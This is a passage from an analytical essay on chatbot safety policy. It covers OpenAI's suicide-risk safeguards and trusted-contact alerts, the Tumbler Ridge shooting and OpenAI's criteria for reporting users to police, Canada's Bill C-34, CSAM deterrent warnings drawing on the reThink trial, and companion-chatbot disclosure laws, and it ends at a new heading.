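The Raines point to test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in tests with a single prompt and 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The second set of tests may also have had harder prompts, so length may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results show that a perfect score on isolated questions is a poor guide to how a model will behave in the kind of conversation that Adam had.

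OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025, it said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by a further 50%. The two results must come from different tests, since a model already 95% reliable can't improve by half. If the rate of safe responses rose by half, it was at most about 67% before the update, so OpenAI's model was still failing in at least a third of these deliberately difficult cases in 2026.

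The May update also addressed users who spread their messages over several chats. A separate model now writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases spanning several chats improved by 39%.

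The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a user as suicidal in a later chat about something else. In OpenAI's tests of everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that such mistakes are rare or mild.

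All these figures for long conversations come from OpenAI's own tests. Outside researchers can write long test conversations, but they can't see the real ones in which the safeguards failed. That makes the sealed transcripts in the Raine case valuable evidence, and the public may learn more about long conversations from the trial than from the company's benchmarks.

### Should the product tell someone else?

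Another person can do things that a chatbot can't, such as sit with the user, remove something dangerous from the house or drive them to a hospital. The Raines say they learned about Adam's conversations only when they searched his devices after his death. An alert would at least have given them a chance to act. However, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. If so, the people around him may have needed to know how urgent the danger was, and a notice as brief as the ones OpenAI now sends to trusted contacts might not have told them.

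OpenAI's announcement of the trusted contact feature quotes Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, as saying that research consistently shows social connection protects people in distress. That research supports the feature's aim, but it does not show that an automated message from a technology company helps as much as a friend who calls unprompted.

Alerts also reduce users' privacy, even when none is sent, because reviewers have to read some of users' most personal conversations to avoid false alarms. Many users may not expect this. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The suit is about human review in general, but the users' objection conflicts with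 the Raines' complaint that OpenAI did not flag Adam's messages for human review.

The number of users limits how much human review is possible. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the work would take 200,000 hours, the full working week of 5,000 reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team. It can promise to review every trusted contact alert within about an hour because the feature covers only adults who have signed up, and presumably because the software forwards only the most serious cases. Extending the service to everyone would require far more staff or a much higher threshold for forwarding cases, and a higher threshold would miss more people.

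A mistaken alert to a friend does less harm than a mistaken call to the police. The friend worries and the user may be embarrassed, but a phone call usually clears it up. OpenAI also leaves out the chat text, which limits what a mistaken alert reveals. But it also means that a contact who receives a correct alert has little information for deciding whether to send a text or drive over at once.

A teenager's situation is different because the alert goes to a parent, whom the teenager did not choose. A parent is probably the right person in most families. But some teenagers are in distress because a parent abuses them, or because they fear how their parents would react to their sexuality, and an alert could make home more dangerous for them. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact with their parents' oversight. That could help a teenager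 who finds it easier to talk to an aunt or a coach, but not if the parents would veto the choice. A better arrangement would let a trained reviewer send the alert to another adult or a professional service when the chat suggests that the home is unsafe, although the reviewer would have to read more of the conversation.

Alerts may also lead people to stop confiding in ChatGPT. Someone who fears that a relative will find out may use vaguer words, switch to another chatbot or say nothing. OpenAI reduces this risk for adults by making the feature optional and warning them before anyone reviews the case. These choices also make the alerts easier to avoid, because users can remove their contact at any time, and the warning might prompt someone determined to keep a plan secret to remove theirs. For adults, this is a reasonable tradeoff for consent, because a user who trusts the feature enough to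 keep it on is more likely to speak openly.

Alerting a trusted contact cannot help users who have nobody to name. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some of them may rely on it because they are alone. Help for these isolated users still depends on ChatGPT's reply and on whether they call the number it gives them. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT before a crisis. Isolated users would probably benefit more from that than from another kind of alert.

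## Tumbler Ridge and reporting users to the police

OpenAI treats threats of self-harm differently from threats to other people, some of which it reports to the police. In June 2025 it decided not to report a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. Eight months later the user killed eight people in a shooting there. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits over that decision, and the shooting is part of the debate over a bill before Canada's Parliament.

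### A flag, a ban and a second account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose chats described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company banned the account but did not report her because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

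OpenAI's staff had disagreed about this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees reviewed the chats. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The chats were still not public when the article appeared in April, so outsiders could not judge whose assessment was more accurate. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said he had deliberately not asked what was in them, to avoid compromising the police investigation.

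Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed it. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. A ban makes sense if the concern is that ChatGPT might help someone plan an attack. But without a report to the police, it does little about the danger that the person might attack anyway, because the company can no longer monitor the user and nobody else has been alerted.

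On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then herself. The attack injured 27 other people.

OpenAI met four federal ministers two weeks later. In a follow-up letter dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer the account to the police under its revised criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in an open letter. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

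O'Leary dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have begun to loosen them before the shooting. She doesn't mention OpenAI reviewing accounts it had banned under the old criteria. When a company lowers its threshold, reviewing the cases that fell just short of the old one is an obvious way to find missed threats. If the new criteria were in place by the winter, such a review might have found this account.

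### How OpenAI decides whom to report

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI described a procedure with four stages:

1. Detection. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known harmful files search for possible violations.
2. Contextual review. Trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass the case on. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, who can appeal.
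3. Deeper investigation. Staff assess a limited number of cases against structured criteria, because these show signs of serious real-world harm. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. Referral. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

Most cases, including most bans for violence, stay between OpenAI and the user.

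The main revision is that OpenAI's criteria now allow for users who never discuss the target, means or timing of an attack with ChatGPT but may still be about to hurt someone. In June 2025 OpenAI looked for imminent planning, and it now looks for imminent risk. Reviewers can find a plan in the text of a chat, but they have to judge a person's risk, perhaps from a long fascination with past attacks or a grudge combined with access to guns. The change should help OpenAI identify more people who keep their plans to themselves, but two reviewers are also more likely to decide the same case differently. OpenAI's post does not list the structured criteria, so outsiders cannot check reviewers' decisions against them.

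The word "imminent" fits the Tumbler Ridge case poorly, because the attack came eight months after OpenAI flagged the account. If OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today, either the chats showed signs of a more immediate danger than the company saw at the time, or the company now interprets "imminent" loosely.

### The lawsuits

Cia Edmonds filed the first reported suit in March 2026, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Her 12-year-old daughter, Maya Gebala, survived the attack with a severe brain injury. Edmonds alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack by giving information about weapons and describing earlier mass killings.

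Victims and families have also sued in a United States federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. They allege that the company was negligent in not reporting the chats. This claim depends less on what ChatGPT wrote than on what OpenAI knew and whether it had a duty to act. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

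OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI will probably also point to these institutions in its defence, arguing that they had chances to prevent the shooting.

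Three days after that report, on 21 September, British Columbia itself sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the suit in a statement reported in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026). Suing in California weakens OpenAI's argument that British Columbia's own interest favours a trial in the province, but it does not affect the practical points about witnesses and records.

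The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It could have, but nobody knows what the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, would have done with a report in June 2025 about violent scenarios that a teenager had typed into a chatbot. They might have visited the home and asked about guns, or they might have filed the report away. Any harm from the call would have been small compared with eight deaths, so even a modest chance of preventing them would have justified it. It's harder to say whether that holds for every similar case.

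### Canada's move towards a legal duty

When Altman apologised in April, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a threat it found. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate large chatbots as well as social media. Its transparency rules would require companies to be much more open about their reports to police, but those rules would not require companies to make such reports.

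The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would require the operator of a social media service to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator. The plan would have to describe the "criteria and processes, if any" the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances, though the operator would have to leave the circumstances out of the public version. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, every type of regulated service would have to disclose its police protocols and notification counts, so chatbots would face a similar requirement.

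The words "if any" leave a large gap, because a company without criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none. Chatbot companies would also have to take emergency measures in a crisis, which The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes as covering self-harm, suicide and violence. The bill lets the government add to these measures by regulation, so it could presumably add a duty to call the police. Sharma welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

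The bill is not yet law. A House of Commons committee began hearings in November, and by 5 December it had one day of public testimony left, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, has said he is open to changes, but most of the argument is about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate.

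### Over 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many cases its staff had investigated, which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

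The figure comes to roughly one referral for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's 900 million or more weekly users. That is a very small share, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the referred users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users the company did not refer. The figure is therefore little help in judging whether the threshold is right. That would require knowing how many cases reached deeper investigation, how many of those OpenAI referred and what the police found.

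Some of this may appear in a Community Safety Report, which OpenAI plans to publish every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing counts of bans, chats it ended or referrals by country.

The same post announced limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. OpenAI said these would begin rolling out within a few weeks.

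| Measure | Users affected | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks | Everyone | Any question about them, whatever the reason |
| More cautious answers where information could be misused | Everyone | Warning signs in recent chats |
| ChatGPT ends the chat | Everyone | Signs that the user is fixating on violence or on seriously hurting someone |
| OpenAI pauses the account for a time | Everyone | Several chats ended for that reason |
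| Less practical information about weapons and security systems | Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 | Any such question, even one that looks harmless |

The first measure relates to Edmonds's claim that ChatGPT described earlier mass killings. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained weapons or compare in detail the harm done by different attacks. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The limit applies whatever the user's reason, so historians and school safety officers also get less detailed answers. Much of the missing detail is available elsewhere online, so the limit is mainly an inconvenience for these users, but this also restricts how much it can hinder an attacker.

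Ending a chat or pausing an account gives OpenAI an option short of a ban. These measures require less evidence than a ban because a novelist who loses a chat about a murder can start another. But they may also hide warning signs from OpenAI's reviewers, since a dangerous user whose chats keep ending can move to another company's chatbot. Ending a chat works best if staff review the conversation afterwards.

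The stricter limits for teenagers depend on OpenAI's guess about a user's age, based on signals such as behaviour. Adults misclassified as children can confirm their age through Persona, an age-verification company. In its summary of OpenAI's post, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still "working to apply" these limits to teenagers whose chats show no violent intent.

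Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with a linked account when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it is working on a similar alert for account pauses. If the deactivation alert had existed in June 2025, it could have reached Van Rootselaar's mother, but only if Van Rootselaar was still 17 and the two had linked their accounts.

### Whether OpenAI should report more people

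Because any threshold that let the killer through looks too high after a massacre, judging OpenAI's fairly requires knowing how many other users it banned over similar chats but didn't report, and who never hurt anyone. If there were ten, it should have reported them all. If there were 50,000, nearly every report would have been a false alarm, as usually happens when searching for something so rare. A lower threshold would also add people whom reviewers consider less dangerous, so a smaller share of them would be real threats.

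The best argument for reporting more people is that the police have information that OpenAI lacks. They may know of earlier calls to the same address or guns registered there, which could make a chat significant even if it means little to a reviewer in California. On this view, OpenAI doesn't need to be confident that someone is dangerous, only that the chat is worth a check by people who can find out more. That is reasonable if the check is a careful visit, but OpenAI can't control what happens after it makes a report.

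In October, OpenAI linked to a report of a case in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. The report, which Rijo summarises, comes from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

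The public evidence doesn't settle whether he was planning to kill the child. The referral may have saved a life, or he may have lost almost two months of freedom and contact with his son only because of what he typed. The case is also a poor illustration of the third-quarter figure. Counting back 54 days from his release puts the start of his detention at about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter began.

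His lawyer also says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. If so, they lacked context they might need to interpret the messages. For example, "Then he waits until the boy is asleep" is fiction if ChatGPT has just offered to continue a crime story, but it may be a confession if ChatGPT has just asked what the user means to do tonight. The replies would also show whether ChatGPT discouraged the idea, went along with it or raised it first, which matters to the defence and could embarrass OpenAI.

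A referral to police should include both sides of the relevant exchange, especially if OpenAI starts to report people on weaker evidence. Sending less would protect the user's privacy, and OpenAI leaves out the chat text when it alerts a suicidal user's trusted contact. But that contact only needs to phone the user, whereas police need the text because they may detain someone.

More reports would also mean more work for OpenAI's reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content it has to read. If OpenAI lowered the threshold without adding staff, reviewers would have less time to judge whether each case was a real threat or fiction.

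### The therapist's duty to warn

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that the law should require AI companies to report threats. Banks have to report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when they believe a patient poses a serious threat. In Giansante's view, a company that sets its own threshold and faces no consequences for a wrong decision will tend to do nothing.

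The best-known precedent for therapists comes from California, where most of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have sued. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The duty applies if the therapist recognised the danger or a competent therapist would have.

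This duty exists because someone who learns in confidence of a danger to other people may be the only one able to prevent it, and that reason applies to OpenAI as well. But a therapist has met the patient, knows their history and can ask what they meant. OpenAI's reviewers read the words of a stranger who may be a novelist, a bored teenager or a researcher testing the filters. A therapist also has options between staying silent and calling the police, such as more frequent sessions or a hospital admission.

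The duty to warn also usually concerns a particular victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose confidential information about a dangerous man. It set out three considerations: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a risk of death or serious injury, and imminent danger. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test is similar, but its revised criteria don't require the user to mention a target. In that respect, the criteria now go further than a therapist's duty, although the company knows less about the person than a therapist would.

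The *Tarasoff* case also bears on British Columbia's claim about a single telephone call. The psychologist did call the police, and it wasn't enough.

### The civil-liberties reply

Critics of a legal duty point to the incentives it would create. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, warns that chatbot companies could become intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to do more than the law requires. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries that platforms will suppress lawful but controversial expression, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

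The objection is stronger for police reports than for deleted posts. A company that fails to report a user who later kills someone can expect lawsuits and, under a reporting duty, a fine, but if it reports a harmless person, nearly all the harm falls on that person. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits already push OpenAI towards reporting when in doubt, and a law that punishes only missed threats would add to that pressure. A better law would also require companies to publish how many of their reports proved groundless.

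A duty to report would also change the constitutional position. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection among the rights the bill may affect. A user could argue more convincingly that the state had searched a private conversation if the law required OpenAI to report them than if OpenAI chose to do so.

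It would also be hard to decide what the duty should cover. A company required to report only the threats it had noticed could reduce its exposure by monitoring chats less, but requiring companies to look for threats would mandate surveillance of everyone's chats. Bill C-34 avoids mandating surveillance with a clause headed "Proactive search of content not required".

Giansante reports that talks between Altman and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, centred on letting Canadian experts, rather than OpenAI, assess flagged chats and decide whether the police need to know. These experts would have no stake in OpenAI's liability and could know more about local services than its reviewers do. They could also send a mental health worker instead of an officer when that would do more good. But more strangers would read private conversations, most of them written by people who were never going to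 hurt anyone.

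## Warnings to people who seek child sexual abuse material

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images and videos of children. They include a message in ChatGPT that interrupts people who ask for such material and tells them where to get help. For some users, this adds a step before a ban or a report to the authorities.

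### What OpenAI announced

The message explains the consequences of seeking CSAM. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, although specialist support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

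The warnings and 24-hour pauses were already in place on the day of the announcement, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). OpenAI also released a tool that detects abuse images and began exchanging information about abuse with other companies through Lantern, a programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Its first tool for police, which is not yet available, will help child-safety investigators search long chat logs and build timelines. Police agencies will need authorisation to use it.

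OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for companies that build products on its models starts with basic steps, such as clear rules, a way for users to report abuse and a plan for who handles the reports. It lists warnings among the measures for developers who are "ready to do more", so a product built on one of these models may refuse a request for CSAM without offering any help. The guidance also suggests that developers consider permanently banning people who even attempt to break the rules on CSAM. A ban is harsher than the 24-hour pause that OpenAI itself starts with, but the guidance also allows for other ways of disrupting an account.

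### How a deterrent warning works

These warnings are based on situational crime prevention, a theory that crime depends partly on opportunity. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime-prevention programmes, the internet makes child sexual abuse material cheap and quick to reach, with apparent anonymity and little risk of being caught. People who see a warning when they search learn that someone has noticed, that the material is illegal and that they can get help to stop. Warnings can also reach people who have only just begun to look, long before the police would.

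Many people who look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) already know that it is illegal, but they learn from the warning that they are not anonymous. The warning works partly by frightening them. A safety tip for a user who means no harm only has to supply a fact. For example, someone who asks which cleaning products are safe to mix already wants to avoid being poisoned. Because a CSAM warning can frighten people, showing one to someone who wasn't looking for CSAM is more harmful than giving an unnecessary safety tip.

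Some ChatGPT users might get such a warning by mistake, such as survivors describing their own abuse or parents worried about a child. A survivor who is accused and locked out for a day may not try to talk about the abuse again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how to respond when people disclose abuse to an AI system.

### The reThink trial on Pornhub

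The main field evidence comes from a trial in Pornhub's search box. In February 2021 the site began showing a warning to users in the United Kingdom who searched for terms associated with CSAM. The warning referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a chatbot built by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against CSAM. The chatbot appeared alongside the warning and gave prewritten replies. Aylo, which operates Pornhub, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*.

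*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Tasmania, puts the total at 4.4 million warnings, based on data from Aylo and the two charities up to August 2023. The true number is probably higher, because the early records are incomplete and the total uses the lower of two conflicting counts for the period after the chatbot's launch.

Searches that triggered a warning became less common over the two years. They made up about 101 of every 100,000 UK searches in July 2021, when the site showed only the warning, and about 80 in July 2022, when it also showed the chatbot. In July 2023 the chatbot was off for most of the month and the figure rose to about 88. This suggests that the warning and chatbot together reduced these searches more than the warning alone. However, the wording of the warning had changed twice in the preceding two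 months, which may also have affected searches.

In the year to April 2023, 2.2 million sessions had at least one warning, and 82% of those had only one. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that many of these users stopped because of the warning. But some of the listed terms are ambiguous, and a person who typed one by chance would probably not have repeated it anyway. The sessions also depended on browser cookies, so a user who returned on another device or in a private window counted as new. The warnings seemed to have no effect in a small group of 5,637 sessions.

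Few people asked for help:

| Outcome, March 2022 to August 2023 | Number | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot displayed | 2.8 million | |
| User asked about Stop It Now | 1,656 | 1 in 1,700 displays |
| User clicked through to its website | 490 | 1 in 5,700 displays |
| User called or chatted with its helpline | 68 contacts, from 46 people | 1 in 41,000 displays |

The figure in the last row could be too low, because staff could identify only people who mentioned a warning or a chatbot. It could also be too high, because some of those people named other websites. Still, about a fifth of new visitors to the charity's website came from the chatbot, which is a large share for a service that people may be too ashamed to look for.

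More people might have called the helpline if it had been open longer. Use of the chatbot peaked at 10 pm, but the helpline closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5 pm on Fridays, and it did not open at weekends. Requests for information also fell over time, perhaps because returning users had learned to ignore the message. ChatGPT has users in every time zone, so limited helpline hours will be a bigger problem for OpenAI.

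The helpline's notes record different reactions to the same warning. Some callers wanted help to change their behaviour. Others panicked, fearing they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Some only wanted staff to remove the warning so they could carry on browsing.

### Randomised experiments with fake websites

The reThink trial had no randomised control group, and the researchers had no data from before the warning began. Jeremy Prichard, who co-wrote the evaluation, had already begun to test warnings in randomised experiments. His team built a working fitness website for young Australian men and placed advertisements for a fake pornography site on it. Software randomly sent visitors who clicked an advertisement either straight to the fake site's entrance or to a full-screen warning first. The team then recorded who tried to enter. The participants did not know they were in a study.

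For legal and ethical reasons, the fake sites did not offer CSAM. The first experiment, *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (2022), used "barely legal" pornography, whose performers are adults but may look younger. It tested four messages, about harm to viewers, harm to the people shown, police tracking and illegality. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), the site instead offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) again used a "barely legal" site and compared a deterrent message with therapeutic ones.

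| Experiment | Participants | Tried to enter with no warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, first experiment | 419 | 73% | 48% (possible illegality and arrest) |
| Picture-upload site | 528 | 60% | 43% (text); 38% (text and an animated arrest) |
| "Barely legal" site, later experiment | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

These are large effects for a single screen of text. CrimeSolutions rates such warnings "Effective" based on the first two experiments. The third experiment is the most useful for OpenAI. The deterrent message worked best, but the therapeutic ones also worked well, so a warning can deter people without relying mainly on threats. A gentler message would also do less harm to someone who receives it by mistake.

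None of the experiments had a group that saw a neutral screen. Some people may have left because of the extra click, whatever the message said. This matters little for ChatGPT, where the warning interrupts the user anyway, but it makes the effect of the wording harder to measure.

### What may not carry over to ChatGPT

Neither the field trial nor the experiments followed people after they left, so the data don't show whether a user who stopped searching on Pornhub gave up or went to another site. ChatGPT users can also run an image model on their own computer, where no company will see the request or send a warning.

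Participants in the experiments had clicked on an advertisement for what looked like legal pornography or a picture swap. They had not typed a request for images of children. The small group that ignored reThink's warnings suggests that people who ask for CSAM outright may be harder to deter.

It is also harder to decide when to step in with a chatbot than with a search box. A list of banned terms can catch a search of a few words, but a request to ChatGPT may develop over many messages and begin as fiction or role play. Pornhub users who saw the warning could also keep watching legal videos, and many did. None of these studies tested a day's suspension, a much stronger response that could make the warning more convincing or just send people elsewhere sooner. On the other hand, a user who is logged in to ChatGPT has good reason to believe that the company knows who they are.

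A trial on ChatGPT could answer some of these questions. OpenAI could block every such request but randomly vary the message, then count how many accounts tried again. That would provide a control group and reduce the double counting that affected reThink, although it wouldn't show who had moved to another product. According to Newsroom America, two academics who advised OpenAI, including Joel Scanlan of the reThink study, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The article doesn't say where the trial took place or what it found.

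### When the law requires a report

United States law requires online providers to do more than warn a user who uploads an abuse image. Once they know of an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline passes such reports to the police. Providers may also report an offence that seems planned or imminent, but the law doesn't require them to search for offences. By contrast, OpenAI sets its own threshold for contacting the police about threats of violence.

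A typed request that produces no image is a harder case. The federal definition of child pornography covers images and videos, not text, though trying to obtain them can also be a crime. OpenAI has said that it reports all instances of CSAM, including requests, to NCMEC, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. This seems to conflict with the sequence announced in November, in which users are reported to the authorities only after repeated violations. OpenAI may send NCMEC only the unambiguous requests, or "authorities" in the announcement may mean the police.

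A user who receives a first warning may not know whether OpenAI has already reported them. One reason not to tell them is that an offender might destroy evidence. But if OpenAI doesn't tell them, the warning shouldn't imply that a first attempt goes unreported.

OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. More users, wider use of image uploads and better detection could each account for part of the increase, so it doesn't show that abuse rose by the same amount.

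Perceptual hash matching, one of two kinds of software used to find CSAM, turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known images. It can recognise a copy even after someone has resized or compressed it. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation supply lists of fingerprints. A match is strong evidence because it links the file to an image already on such a list, but the method can't find new images.

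Classifiers fill this gap by estimating whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. The one OpenAI released in November also indicates whether the image may be AI-generated, a problem discussed in a later section on the sexualised images made by Grok. In OpenAI's evaluation on user-uploaded images, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool but found about the same number of abusive ones, so its flags were about twice as likely to be correct.

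Many flags don't lead to a confirmed case. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, but both support having a person look at the image before the company reports anyone. Software could, for example, flag a photo that a parent took to show a doctor a child's rash.

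OpenAI offers the classifier for free, but only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST provides free software, Coop, for both tasks, so a small company doesn't have to build its own.

A report also has to help the police find the suspect. OpenAI advises developers to include as much information as they can to identify the person and direct the case to the right jurisdiction, and to keep records in case investigators ask for more. OpenAI should likewise keep a copy of anything it has reported when it removes a flagged conversation from a ChatGPT user's account.

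## Companion chatbots and the duty to say they are not human

A disclosure tells users about the product, unlike a warning about abuse material, which concerns what the user is doing. California, New York and the European Union now require some products to tell users that they are talking to software. It is hardest to say what these disclosures achieve on companion chatbots, because many users already know that the chatbots are not human.

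### Why people grow attached to software

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character and keeps up the relationship over many conversations. Character.AI and Replika are well-known examples. New York's first companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (New York State Senate, 2025), lists three features of such products: they remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. If a user mentions a job interview on Monday, the chatbot may ask on Tuesday how it went.

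People usually get the kind of attention a companion chatbot gives from someone who cares about them, and they can respond warmly to it even when they know it comes from a program. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that a chatbot engages the same mental channel people use to talk to each other, so a few natural-sounding replies can make it seem to have a mind. Researchers writing on the Oxford Uehiro blog question whether a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects users from this tendency to see a mind in a chatbot. They concede that even the design change they propose may not override it.

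*Companion chatbots* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) notes that loneliness adds to the appeal of these products. A chatbot answers at three in the morning and never gets tired of a subject. Some users may even prefer that it isn't human, because they can confess something embarrassing without anyone thinking less of them. A notice can correct a user's false belief that the chatbot is human, but this kind of attachment may not depend on that belief.

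### What SB 243 requires in California

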